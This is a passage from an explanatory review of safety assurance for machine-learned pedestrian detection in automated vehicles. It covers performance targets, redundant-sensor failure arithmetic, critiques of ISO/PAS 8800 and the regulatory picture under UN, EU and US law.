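Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data are particularly weak evidence about false alarms, because a simulated scene contains only what somebody put there. They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It braked in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. Even perfect detection would not have prevented one of these collisions, in which the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and braking had hardly reduced the car's speed of 16 metres per second before the impact.

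### Where the performance target comes from

The example of the child gave no basis for the 99%. This is Werling and colleagues' main objection to ISO/PAS 8800, which they argue presumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for the perception component. ISO 21448 suggests making this translation but is vague about how to do it. AMLAS also takes acceptable risk targets as an input.

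As a rough example, suppose a child steps out in front of the vehicle once per 100,000 kilometres, and the developer accepts one collision with such a child per 100 million kilometres. If every missed child is hit, the detector may miss only one in 1,000, so the 1% limit is ten times too lenient. Demonstrating that the detector meets the stricter limit takes 2,995 encounters, or about 300 million kilometres of driving if the developer waits for them to happen in traffic.

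Werling and colleagues propose to reduce this burden with redundant sensors. In their example, the vehicle brakes if at least two of three sensors (camera, LiDAR and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the researchers estimate their miss rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

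$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing the whole vehicle would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. BMW's framework then uses such measurements in simulations of the whole vehicle to estimate the remaining risk.

The assumption of independence could be wrong if the camera and LiDAR networks share a training flaw, such as the same people missing from both sets of labels. If such a flaw made both networks miss the pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, the real failure rate would be about 90 times the calculated one. Werling and colleagues first assume independence, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

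In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) question how much of the problem is specific to AI, since a system of hand-written rules also meets situations that its developers did not foresee. They consider the quality and coverage of datasets, the opacity of networks and their sensitivity to small input changes to be specific to AI. Like Werling and colleagues, they find that ISO/PAS 8800 does not connect the analysis of the vehicle with that of the AI component. Data requirements therefore depend heavily on work done before anyone chooses a network. If engineers never consider a child between parked cars, a careful dataset process may not add that case.

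More fundamentally, it is uncertain whether anyone can specify complete coverage of an open world. Nolte and colleagues hold that developers can never eliminate this uncertainty. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and others, who argue that there is still no settled way to decide whether a safety case covers a given concern well enough.

This doubt is justified for rare, severe cases. The usual reply is that a safety case has to show only that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can narrow the operational design domain, monitor vehicles in service and, as Nolte and colleagues demand for severe cases, stop the fleet until they have fixed a problem. They can also put an upper bound on how often unlisted hazards occur without knowing what they look like. If reviewers find none in 3,000 randomly chosen hours of driving, they can be 95% confident that such hazards occur less than once per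 1,000 hours. However, this bound is far too weak for a fleet that drives millions of hours, and it depends on the reviewers recognising a new hazard when they see one.

### What the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. However, Nolte and colleagues note that product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards and industry practice. A manufacturer that ignores ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore have to explain why its own method is as good.

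UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires the manufacturer to document the system's safety and the approval authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management, but it sets no minimum amount of training data and no limit on label errors. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, built around a safety case, was due for a vote in June 2026. It would bind manufacturers only after it enters into force, and only in countries that apply it. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also focuses on the system's behaviour and the manufacturer's safety management.

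Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers also have to look for biases and gaps in the data. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They will not apply directly to automated vehicles either, because Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the act. Instead, the EU has to take the act's requirements, including those in Article 10, into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

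In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which contain no requirements for training data. NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Federal regulators therefore usually examine training data only after a problem has occurred. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless vehicles.
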